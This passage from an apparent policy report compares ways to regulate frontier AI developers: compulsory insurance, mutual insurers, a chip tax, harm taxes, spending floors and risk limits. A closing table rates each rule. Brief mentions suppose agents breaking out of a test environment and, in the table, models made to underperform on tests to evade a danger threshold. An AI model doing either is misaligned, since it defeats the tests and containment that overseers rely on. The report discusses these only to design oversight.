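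Compulsory insurance would make companies pay some of the cost of an accident in advance, through premiums. Insurers can also inspect a company and refuse to cover it until it improves. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. Trout argues that a similar specialist insurer could regulate frontier developers.

He warns against a broad law requiring every AI company to carry a small insurance policy, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to challenge it. He would instead require the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes, and would ban captives. Developers could meet the requirement by forming a mutual, an insurer owned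 by its customers. If they didn't, the government could make existing insurers jointly provide the coverage.

Insurers do not offer cover on this scale today. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models has a limit of $50 million, a fortieth of what Trout would require. Insurers who specialise in AI say developers face potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Insurers are retreating from these risks (Allen 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). After talking with insurers, Trout expects premiums of 6% to 10% of the policy limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million unless the government steps in.

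A mutual insurer could pay for some long-term research, because its members would share the savings from fewer accidents. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one that would enforce standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool safety research. But an insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the most it would have to pay. If a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage, society's expected loss is $2 billion a year. An insurer with a $2 billion limit expects to lose only $2 million a year, so it would not spend $10 million a year to remove the risk, even though society would gain far more than that.

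Trout also finds that insurers have handled known types of uncertainty fairly well but were unprepared for events nobody had considered, such as the 11 September attacks. Some of the most serious AI accidents could be events of this kind. Insurers also struggle when harm appears long after its cause, as with asbestos, because the company responsible may have closed by the time its victims sue.

### A tax on chips

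Charles Jones ends his slides by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. He raised the idea again in his interview with Gilson, but did not propose a rate. Tax officials would have to count chips but would not have to judge what a researcher was trying to do. A 10% tax would raise the $100 billion a year that Jones finds easy to justify only if chip sales were $1 trillion a year.

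The tax would also slow capability research a little. If it made compute 10% more expensive and a company's budget stayed the same, the company could buy about 9% less. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the company's capability research would slow by about 5%. But the tax would also make safety research and customer service more expensive, and a careful company would pay as much per chip as a reckless one. Exempting chips used for safety would encourage companies to label other chips as safety chips, and companies could avoid a national tax by moving their chips abroad.

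Economists usually recommend taxing harm itself. The 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles) emphasized testing, approval and liability. The latest revision, from 2026, explains where taxes on harm fall short. In its theoretical model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or test it first on a limited number of users. Nobody knows how much harm the system will do, and the developer may be more optimistic than the regulator.

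If the government taxes harm after it happens, the developer considers only the tax it expects to pay. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, so the expected tax is $1 billion. A developer that puts the chance at 0.2% expects to pay only $100 million, so it will release a model that earns $300 million even though the expected damage is more than three times as large. Limits on what a company can pay make the problem worse.

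The government could instead tax expected harm before release, with a correction for the developer's optimism. But officials can't observe what a developer believes, and optimistic developers could pretend to be worried to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator does better by limiting the number of users during testing, then using the results to approve or forbid a wider release. This works whatever the developer believes, but they measure success by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that badly misjudged the risk would set the wrong limits.

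A chip tax doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of harm, so it avoids disagreement over those estimates but also doesn't reward a developer for being careful. Its main advantage is the revenue, which could support research for many years if lawmakers reserved it for research. A public agency would also be freer than a company to fund work that might produce unwelcome findings. However, its researchers would still need access to the newest models, and the agency would need enough expertise to choose good projects.

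### What a floor can do that a risk limit can't

A good reply to the objection that spending rules regulate the wrong thing is that an auditor can measure how much compute a company used last quarter, but not the disasters it might cause next year. Classifying research as safety or capability is difficult, as earlier examples showed, but the auditor can at least examine experiments that have already taken place. The same percentage also applies to every company, though some have to change more than others to reach it.

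A spending floor can also support research that companies might neglect under a limit on near-term risk. Suppose a company can use its safety compute either to monitor its agents, which would lower next month's risk from 1.2% to 0.9%, or to look for a way of building safer models, which might take four years. Under a 1% monthly risk limit, it would have to choose monitoring to keep operating. It would face the same choice every month and might never start the longer project. The AI Futures Project lists this as a weakness of the risk limit, its preferred rule, and also warns that poorly run risk assessments could displace rules that are harder to game.

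### Combining a modest floor with a risk limit

Lawmakers could use a floor to support long-term research and a risk limit to stop dangerous work. A floor of 10% of compute would fall within the range that the AI Futures Project wants to test first. The invented company from earlier sections would have to double its safety research from 5 to 10 of its 100 units.

If assessors then put the company's risk for the coming month at 1.5%, above a limit of 1%, the company could add monitoring, strengthen its security or delay a training run. If the extra monitoring took 5 units, these should come from capability research or from customers, and should not count towards the floor. If monitoring did not bring the risk below 1%, the company would have to stop some of the dangerous work, but its 10 units of safety research could continue.

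Requiring safety research and also letting assessors stop dangerous training runs could still protect the public if one of the two rules failed. If the assessors were too lenient, the company would still have to do safety research, and if that research achieved nothing, the assessors could still stop a dangerous run. The combination would cost more than either rule alone, and it would not protect the public if both failed.

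The floor could come first, because auditors can check compute before anyone agrees on how to estimate the chance of a takeover. Meanwhile, assessors could publish risk estimates without legal force. They could also predict how often smaller, more frequent incidents will happen, such as agents breaking out of a test environment, and the government could compare those predictions with what happened. Repeated bad predictions would be a reason not to give the assessors' risk estimates legal force, although good ones would not prove that assessors could judge the risk of a catastrophe.

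| Rule | What someone must measure | Main way to game it | Does it pay for long-term research? | Dependence on a competent, fair regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending floor | Compute and the purpose of research | Relabel other work as safety research | Yes | Moderate; auditors must classify research |
| Limit on assessed risk | Chance of a future catastrophe | Hide evidence or press assessors for low estimates | Little | Very high |
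| Age limit on models used for AI research | Training dates and uses of models | Upgrade old models or disguise research as product work | No, unless combined with a floor | Moderate |
| Shift of resources at a danger threshold | Capability, automation and risk | Make models underperform on tests | Mostly after the threshold is crossed | High |
| Liability | Harm and who caused it | Destroy evidence or keep industry standards low | Little | Low for regulators, high for courts |
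| Compulsory insurance | Likely insured losses | Use a captive or exclude catastrophes | Some, especially through a mutual | Moderate; officials must set the terms |
| Chip tax | Number and value of chips | Move chips abroad | Yes, if lawmakers reserve the revenue | Low for collection, high for awarding grants |
| Modest floor with a risk limit | Compute, its purpose and the chance of catastrophe | Relabel research and press assessors | Yes | High, but the floor still works if assessors fail |
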